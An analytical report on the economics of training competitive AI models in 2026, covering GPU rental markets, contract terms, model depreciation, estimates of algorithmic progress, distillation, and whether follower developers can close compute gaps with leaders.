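
When a developer rents compute, the risk moves to the cloud company, which charges for bearing it, and partly to Nvidia. According to 中财网, Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers.

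Burch and Margulies report that the market for used chips had dried up in mid-2026 because owners were keeping their old ones. An H100 that earned about $2 an hour was worth more to run than to sell, and a new B300, a faster version of the B200, was easier to buy than a used H100. An owner who wanted to leave the market could probably have sold at little loss, but could not count on such unusual conditions lasting.

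Borrowing is another obstacle. Burch and Margulies write that buyers could order new B300 servers with 10–20% down. But chips age quickly, so lenders heavily discount them as collateral and lend mainly against signed customer contracts, which a developer buying chips to train its first model doesn't have. Interest rates vary widely even for cloud companies. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave paid 7% on most of its debt, while investors in its newer bonds wanted 15–16%. On a $130 million cluster, annual interest would be about $9 million at the lower rate and $20 million at the higher one.

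Idle time also makes owning chips less attractive to a small buyer. An H100 rented for a full year at $2.74 an hour costs $24,000. Depreciation and interest on an owned one come to about $15,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it. Owning is therefore cheaper only if the chip is in use more than about 63% of the time. A large developer can fill the gaps between training runs with experiments or by serving customers, but a firm that trains one model and then spends months studying and selling it may not be able to keep its chips that busy.

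### Contracts and deposits

A developer that rents on demand pays by the hour and can stop at any time. With a reserved contract, it books chips for some months, usually at a lower rate. The largest contracts run for several years and often require a prepayment. According to Burch and Margulies, most compute is sold on "take-or-pay" terms, under which the customer pays the agreed price even if it doesn't use the chips. Cloud companies need the certainty of those payments to borrow money.

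Longer contracts tend to be cheaper per hour. Cape Fear Advisors compares prices per megawatt of computing capacity, the unit in which cloud companies report their largest deals:

| Length of commitment | Contract | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave, signed in the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and with Google | $22–50 million (estimate by the bank HSBC) |
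| 3 years | IREN, recent contracts | over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Nvidia | about $18 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

Contract length does not explain all of these price differences. The parties signed on different dates, for different chips, and the sellers do not all measure megawatts the same way. A customer with good credit also gets a better price. The two SpaceX contracts have the same exit terms, but Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one customer pays $5.27 per GPU-hour and the other $11.46.

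A long contract has a low price but commits the renter to a large total payment. Over five years Microsoft will pay IREN about $48 million per megawatt, slightly more than the $43–45 million IREN spent on the chips and the data centre. A start-up that signed such a contract would commit to spending as much as an owner but would have no chips to sell at the end.

An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster for the 10²⁵ run needs around 4 megawatts. Cloud companies negotiate the terms for thousands of connected chips case by case. CoreWeave has contracts of three to six months, at about twice the yearly price of IREN's three-year contracts. Burch and Margulies found that few customers will commit for more than 12 months because they fear being stuck with outdated chips, while cloud companies and their lenders strongly prefer contracts of several years.

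A firm that wants a guaranteed supply of chips for a series of models can face a deposit larger than the whole cost of a single run. IREN's recent customers prepaid 45–55% of the cost of the chips, and Microsoft prepaid about a third. On the $130 million cluster, a prepayment at IREN's recent rate would be $58–71 million, at least three times the rent for 90 days. These customers want chips for years, so the figure does not apply to a firm renting for a single run.

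### Rental prices in 2026

Chip rental prices rose for most of 2026 while the price of using AI models fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A newcomer that rents its chips therefore has higher costs and can't charge as much for the use of its model.

The H100 rented for around $2 an hour in June. According to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), the H100 price on Ornn, a trading platform for compute, rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, apparently because firms that could not get newer chips turned to older ones. Prices varied widely within those 30 days.

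On 1 October, the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17–21%. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the increase brought the H100 to $4.50, compared with $2.95 in May, and the B300 to $9.50, compared with $6.10. These prices apply to a fairly small part of Nebius's business, since most customers have longer contracts.

Two weeks later, the index of completed rentals was $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53. Sellers advertise these rates to customers without a contract, and large customers can often negotiate. The EconoTimes report warns against comparing the two figures directly because they come from different data and different days. For a small developer, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $19 million at the index price, $25 million at the advertised median and $31 million at Nebius's rate.

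On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply." According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, rents in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall to new US export controls, which had left more chips for the American market, and to costlier borrowing and delays in building data centres, which had reduced demand.

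The summary adds three smaller pieces of evidence. The head of Featherless AI, a company that runs open models for customers, had obtained three- to five-year contracts at 20% below October's average price. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

Companies that track GPU rental prices saw no glut. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report from early December, gives Ornn's price for a B200 as $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported a rise from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn's head of markets described the November fall as a one-time dip after the US government restricted remote access to chips. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026)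 shows the prices of the two Blackwell chips moving in opposite directions in the same week.

Most of these figures can be true at once. A fall of 8.8% in two weeks is compatible with a rise of 40% over three months. The sharpest falls were in multi-year contracts, while the trackers mostly follow short rentals. The two can diverge because the price of a long contract reflects what both sides expect rents to be in later years. If a chip rents for $9 an hour and everyone expects that to last, a three-year contract also costs about $9 an hour. If people instead expect $9 this year, $5 next year and $3 the year after, the fair contract price drops to $5.67, or 37% less, even though today's rent is unchanged.

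财联社 reports that Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said rents for large training clusters were still rising. If he is right, the glut helped customers with small jobs more than firms training near-frontier models. But Musk was selling such clusters, and the price indices do not list them separately. Among the trackers, Ornn's B200 price was about a third higher than SemiAnalysis's, so any dollar estimate of a training bill is uncertain by at least that much.

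### Leaving a rental contract early

A developer with time left on a contract can try to rent the chips to someone else. Its loss on leaving is then

hours remaining × chips × (contract rent − rent from the new user × share of hours let)

The result depends mostly on the length of the commitment. In the table below, a developer rents 3,200 H100s for a 90-day run and then leaves the market. Each H100 costs $2.74 an hour on demand and $2.00 an hour under either of the longer contracts.

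| Contract | Total rent | Still owed after the run | Loss if sublet at 35% below the contract rent | Loss if not sublet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $19 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| One year | $56 million | $42 million | $15 million | $42 million |
| Three years | $168 million | $154 million | $54 million | $154 million |

These losses come on top of the rent for the run itself. With the three-year contract, the developer can lose more than the $45 million, before interest, that it would lose by buying the chips and reselling them at a 35% discount. So a long lease lacks the low exit cost that the theory of contestable markets requires. In Schmalensee's example, many entrants were deterred even when only a tenth of the entry cost was sunk, and here the developer forfeits about a third of what it still owes.

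Subletting works best when rents are rising. A developer that signed at $2.00 in June and sublet at $2.74 in October would have made a profit. When rents fall, subletting means taking a loss, and many firms face that loss at once. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, from early December, relays brokers' accounts of AI start-ups that may have committed to more servers than they could use. If they all look for subtenants at the same time, they push down the price each of them gets.

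A developer also has to find a subtenant that wants its particular cluster, and the contract has to allow subletting. Burch and Margulies describe chip rental as many small markets that differ by chip type, cluster size and network. A firm with 3,200 connected chips may have to split them among smaller users, who do not need a fast network linking all 3,200 and will not pay for one.

The largest developers can negotiate better exit terms. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google run until 2029, but that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic handed chips back in November and that SpaceX cut its rents. SpaceX, which owned the chips, had to find new customers for them. For a small developer renting 3,200 H100s at $2.74 an hour each,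 90 days' notice would cost $19 million, as much as the training run, unless it could use the chips in the meantime. The cloud company can also use the clause to end the contract when it finds a better customer.

### Who gets the chips first

All this assumes that a small firm can get a large cluster when it needs one, but Burch and Margulies argue that it often cannot. They say leading neoclouds such as Nebius prefer large, creditworthy customers, mainly because lenders do. A bank considering a $100 million equipment loan to a cloud company will approve it easily if the customer renting the equipment is one of America's 500 largest companies, but will hesitate if the customer is a young start-up.

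Small customers therefore end up with small cloud companies and pay more. These companies have higher costs, borrowing at 11% or more when established neoclouds pay about 9%. Many run clusters of less than a megawatt, and a megawatt is enough to power about 800 H100s. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a year on 800 chips, by which time the model might be well behind the frontier. A start-up that wants to finish in three months has to rent from larger providers, which are the least interested in its business.

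Brokers told Burch and Margulies that demand exceeded supply by 50 to 1. The figure is anecdotal and probably counts the same demand several times, since customers ask many sellers during a shortage. Margulies also heads American Compute, so he has a commercial interest in the market. But other evidence that autumn also suggested strong demand. According to Scott, Nebius's managers said they could already sell all of the company's capacity for 2027. The glut reported in late November may have improved a small firm's chances, though lenders prefer safe tenants even when there is no shortage.

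### Cloud companies as investors and rivals

Some developers have avoided the queue for cloud compute by taking investment from a cloud company. The company gets a stake in the developer, which spends much of the money on the company's cloud. Microsoft invested in OpenAI this way, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 report. They found that the cloud companies had gained substantial rights to equity and revenue, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and in return got discounted computing power. The staff saw three risks to competition. Other developers might find it harder to get chips and skilled staff, the partnered developers might find it expensive to switch cloud companies, and the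 cloud companies might learn sensitive technical and business information about firms they also compete with.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) raised similar concerns in April 2024, when it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. It then decided that it could not review Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic as mergers. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. These decisions concerned the CMA's legal powers, so they do not settle whether the partnerships harm competition.

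In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) conclude that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have so far made it much easier for AI developers to enter the market. They find little evidence that the three companies have unduly restricted developers' choices. But they note that the three seem to win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of cloud computing in general, and that customers could become locked in later. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, although the authors state that the views are their own.

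Both assessments can be correct because they concern different firms. A partnership helps the developer that gets it, and the investor bears much of the loss if the model fails. Developers without one compete for the remaining chips. A developer with a partner is also less free to leave, since it may have to rewrite software and renegotiate contracts before it can train elsewhere. A large developer can still use several suppliers, as Anthropic does by renting from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, but a start-up has less bargaining power.

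### What nobody can hand back

Whatever the contract, a developer cannot recover what it has spent on computation or on the salaries of the people who planned it. In four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total development cost. Hardware made up almost all of the rest, with energy at only 2–6%. If that pattern held for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at $2.74 an hour, the full cost, including experiments before the final run, would be roughly $30–150 million, and renting would affect only the computing part.

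In exchange, the developer has a set of trained parameters. These do not wear out, so their value depends on what other companies release. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly that value falls. It uses weekly sales from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from many companies by changing one line of code. The data run from February 2024 to October 2026 and include 62 "frontier" model versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at release.

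The typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and three quarters within 20 weeks. After a year it had about 4% of its original share left. Rivals' newer models took around four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took most of the rest. Developers usually stopped offering a version after 16 months.

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a model of how customers choose. When prices are stable and rivals keep up with the frontier, a version loses share at the rate

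θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's current share, and g is how fast the frontier advances. They estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 15. For a version with a small share, a frontier that advances by 1.2 standard deviations a year is enough to produce the 96% loss.

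A version's revenue can fall by less than its share of the marketplace. The marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than at the start, or 39% less under a stricter definition of the frontier. But the marketplace grew faster than the large developers did, and at their growth rate the fall in revenue would have been 67–78%.

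A newcomer therefore depends on the market continuing to grow. If total spending on models stayed flat and a version lost share at the measured rate, its lifetime revenue would be less than four months of revenue at the launch rate. To recover $19 million in compute rent, the model would have to bring in about $5 million a month at launch, after running costs. A developer that gave up after six months could expect to sell the model for about a fifth of its original value, and only if a buyer preferred it to free open-weight models.

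The results vary by use. In programming, which accounts for half of the marketplace's classified traffic, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. Zhang and colleagues also note that OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems probably move more slowly. A small developer with a specialised product may therefore have longer to recover its costs than one that competes for programmers.

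The study also bears on Stiglitz's argument that a price war after entry leaves a newcomer with nothing to cover its sunk costs. Developers rarely changed the listed price of a version already on sale, but the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year because new versions offered more for the money. An entrant might therefore lose customers even if it kept its price and its margin on each sale.

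The same study estimates that the capability a developer carries over into its next version loses about 39–50% of its value a year, which is less than the model itself loses. That capability includes what the staff have learned, and it is useful mainly to a firm that goes on to train another model. An investor who wants to leave could recover part of its value by selling the whole company, provided that the staff stay.

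## How fast the cost of matching an earlier frontier model falls

A new model loses customers quickly because rivals catch up with it. How fast they catch up also matters to a newcomer, since a firm that cannot afford to train today's best model can wait until the same ability costs less. Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given ability range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60, partly because they measure different things.

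### The halving time

Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every h months. If the first model at that level took C₀, a developer starting t months later needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The best-known value of h, eight months, comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-examines that study. With h = 8, the compute needed halves three times in 24 months, falling to an eighth. A run that took 10²⁵ FLOP would then need 1.25 × 10²⁴, and at $2.74 per GPU-hour the rent would fall from $19 million to $2.4 million.

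Many papers give a yearly factor r instead of a halving time. The halving time in months is 12 / log₂(r), so a fourfold fall each year means a halving every six months.

### Better algorithms and better data

A better algorithm reduces error more with each operation. Better data has a similar effect, because a developer that filters out junk web pages uses less compute on text that teaches the model little.

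Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better models separately. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. Everything in the experiment was public, so a newcomer could have used all of it.

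Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two higher estimates, a 2025 guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a finding of about three times a year for open models after excluding the effect of falling hardware prices.

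Ho has since become less confident in his 2024 figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he accepts a criticism that the method could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. His best guess has still risen, to about 10 times a year, because it includes post-training, which most studies leave out. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times a year.

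*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year. For each score on a benchmark index, it takes the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. One commenter on the post thought 16 to 26 times was reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for progress in algorithms. Such lines also rest on few models, and Ho mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

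For a run that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimates lead to very different bills two years later:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Compute after 24 months | Rent at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 18 months | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | $7.4 million |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 13 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $5.4 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |
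| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 10²³ | $190,000 |
| *Catch-Up*, upper figure | 60 times | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ | $5,300 |

The lowest figures leave out most of what a follower can use, such as post-training and outputs from other companies' models. The highest figure includes all of that, but it also counts gains from tuning a model to the benchmark. The fifty-fold fall that Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found among major developers over 29 months is about fivefold a year, in the middle of the range.

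### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with modern components and then replacing them with older ones. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

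Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. One is the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data.

A little algebra shows why a saving can grow with scale. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error is a × C^(−α) under the old method and b × C^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α. To match an old run of size C, the new method needs a run that is smaller by the factor

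f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents were equal, f would be the same at every scale. Because β is larger, f rises with C. In the experiments, according to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. Developers with large budgets therefore benefited much more from the same ideas.

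This matters less for a firm close behind the leaders than for a hobbyist. Based on the slope between Epoch AI's two figures, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have gained about 2.6 times less from the Transformer, while a hobbyist would have lost most of the benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that better data helps small models more, since they have little capacity to waste on poor text.

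The more serious problem is that a past rate may not continue. Every firm that tries to match GPT-5 will start with a Transformer, as OpenAI did, so the gain from abandoning LSTMs is no longer available. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of models that activate only part of their parameters for each token. Such models appear to improve by 63% a year as they grow when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

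A large weakness of the study is that its results for large models depend on extending its curves by about five orders of magnitude. Its biggest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. The study also included no experiments on data and covered innovations only through 2023, before reinforcement learning became important.

### Cheaper computation

The dollar cost of a run also depends on how much computation a dollar buys. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, report that the price performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. When the compute requirement and the price of computation both fall, their rates add:

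1/h(total) = 1/h(algorithms) + 1/h(hardware)

Halving times of eight and 24 months combine to give a halving time of six months, so after two years the cost would be a sixteenth of the original, instead of the eighth that the eight-month rate alone would give. Costs in image recognition have fallen at a similar rate. Heim and Pilz write that training a system to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a halving about every six months. The separate halving times for that field, nine months for algorithms and two years for hardware, combine to give six and a half months.

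The price of renting an H100 rose by more than a third between June and October 2026. With that increase, an eightfold fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model would have cut the rental bill by a factor of less than six.

### Copying methods

A follower can also avoid the cost of discovering a method. Researchers change employers and talk to each other, and outsiders can often work out a method from a few public hints. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a firm can then assign people to it with less fear of failure.

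The evidence comes from individual cases and doesn't give a yearly rate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team responded to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, before DeepMind had published its methods, the team had a system that used about half the compute and scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies similarly built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that o1 took very roughly 4 × 10²⁵.

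However, even a firm that learned everything about the leader's model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. The leader can also copy its followers, which is especially easy when they publish their models.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A developer can skip pre-training by downloading an open-weight model and paying only for post-training. If post-training took about a fifth of R1's compute, as Erben and colleagues reported, then a firm that started with an equally good base model would need only that fifth, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Renting that much compute would cost about $1.5 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

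When a company releases a model's parameters, the training cost of matching that model immediately falls to zero for everyone, rather than declining steadily. A newcomer can then build on the model, but cannot expect to earn much by selling the same ability.

How fast the cost falls also depends on whether other firms release their models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, and that Meta has wavered about whether to publish its newest ones. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after the success of R1.

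### Distillation

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a large number of questions, and a developer trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. Written-out reasoning from a good teacher contains far more useful information per word than ordinary web text, so the student learns with less compute.

An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's article on software progress, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which served as the teacher model, but a follower doesn't need to spend that compute either, because a rival has already trained the teacher.

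DeepSeek provided a more recent test when it trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced by R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
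| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The smallest student model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. On GPQA, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA.

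Evidence on broad ability points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the compute. Its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Savings seem similar for OpenAI's small models. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

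Distilled models often do worse than their scores suggest, particularly on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. They also have trouble learning to reason across many kinds of task from copied answers alone, and usually need reinforcement learning of their own. So a firm that relies on distillation must still build or buy training environments and pay for the compute to use them.

Collecting enough output from a stronger model to train on is less of an obstacle. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Based on the number of exchanges Anthropic alleges, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

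### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Falling costs do not by themselves bring followers closer to the frontier. In a working paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can build more capable models.

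Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower trains with 10²⁵, and the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months for both. After 24 months, training is eight times as efficient. The follower's run is then equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency, which nearly matches the leader's original run. But the leader's run is now equivalent to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten.

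The same reasoning gives the time a follower must wait before it can match a model that already exists. If the follower has g times less compute, then

waiting time = h × log₂(g)

With a tenfold compute gap and an eight-month halving time, the follower needs 27 months to match the leader's current model. This assumes that both firms get the same improvements and keep their compute constant. If the leader instead multiplies its compute by five every year, as frontier developers roughly have, the gap grows to 250-fold in two years. The follower would then need more than five years to match the leader's newest model.

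Heim and Pilz also describe conditions that help followers. Some tasks have a ceiling. Once a model reads handwriting almost perfectly, for instance, a better one adds little value. Leaders may also publish their models. In markets such as trading, however, even a slightly better model can bring in most of the rewards.

### Goldstein and Salib's fast followers

Goldstein and Salib argue that training is not a barrier to competition because its cost falls so quickly. The best model in the world is extremely expensive, they say, but an equally good one is cheap six months later, so leaders can charge high prices only briefly. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. A second company could build a competing line a few years after the first, and the waste from duplicating the track would soon be trivial.

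Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that V3, a better model, had cost just over $5 million. They place this a year after GPT-4's release, but the interval was about 21 months. The two figures probably don't cover the same things. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million, and DeepSeek's figure also covers only a final run. On that basis the cost fell about eightfold, halving every seven months, which is close to the rate in the 2024 study.

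With an eight-month halving time, a developer that waits six months saves only about 40%. The cost takes more than two years to fall tenfold, or one year on Epoch AI's faster estimate. To match the leader within six months on a small budget, a follower also needs a shortcut such as distillation or someone else's open model.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a developer that spends much less ends up only a little worse, because capability rises slowly with compute. This argument works better for a firm content to be slightly behind. Scaling studies allow a rough check. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for the fall in avoidable error with compute, and an influential 2022 study found 0.154. By these estimates, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has 24% to 43% more avoidable error, and halving avoidable error would take 90 to 1,700 times as much compute.

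Whether customers would notice the difference between the two models depends on the task. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, ten times more compute could raise a score from 50% to about 69%, which many users would pay for. They would not pay for the extra compute on a task where both models almost always succeed.

Critics also object that DeepSeek's $5 million figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published cost excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. The comparison between the two models is fair, but repeating DeepSeek's work would produce a model that people can already download for free. A newcomer that wants to sell something better has to do new research or copy unpublished methods.

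### Can a follower close a tenfold gap?

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether developers with ten times less compute can make up the difference. A method that improves everyone's efficiency equally doesn't narrow the gap, so the answer depends on whether methods help developers with less compute more.

Epoch AI doubts that research favors companies with little compute. Scarcity pushes smaller companies to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing an idea properly takes a lot of compute, and the richest developers can outbid others for researchers. Junior scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most major advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

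*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the coding-model company Magic, is an exception. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. A model trained for about $4 million then predicted text better than every publicly available open base model. This shows that a small budget for the final run can be enough to overtake other open developers. It is weaker evidence about the frontier because the comparison leaves out closed models and post-training, and the two costs exclude the research that produced the method.

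Copying helps, in Epoch AI's view, but not by a factor of ten. Distillation is the one method that clearly favours followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's tentative guess is that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, and the waiting time would fall by more than half:

| Halving time | Wait with a tenfold gap | Wait after a fourfold saving |
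|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 11 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 5 months |

The bottom row is closest to the four-to-seven-month lags that open-weight models have recently shown on benchmarks. It may be too favourable, because fast estimates of progress already include some distilled models, so the row counts part of the saving from distillation twice.

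Goldstein and Salib disagree with Epoch AI less than it appears. A follower with a tenth of the compute can supply a market that has room for products some months old, but matching last year's model cheaply does not help much if most of the money goes to whoever has the best model.

### Private models and faster research at the top

Followers depend on access to the leaders' models and methods. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use or offers it only to selected customers, nobody else can train a model on its outputs. Under the waiting-time formula, each doubling of the advantage leaders get from secret methods adds one halving time to a follower's wait, or eight months at the 2024 rate.

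AI may be creating such an advantage, because the richest developers can use more copies of the best models in their own research. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. These figures do not measure how much faster developers find better training methods, since researchers must still wait for experiments to finish.

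In November 2026, OpenAI published more direct evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is the average error a base model makes when it predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

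Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This may have made followers look stronger than they were, because the pre-training performance they were trying to match barely changed. The loss then dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model is further ahead still.

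The cause of the acceleration is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that reading, much of the jump is a one-time correction. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the curve's shape could partly be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. OpenAI says it tested the models on a small amount of text.

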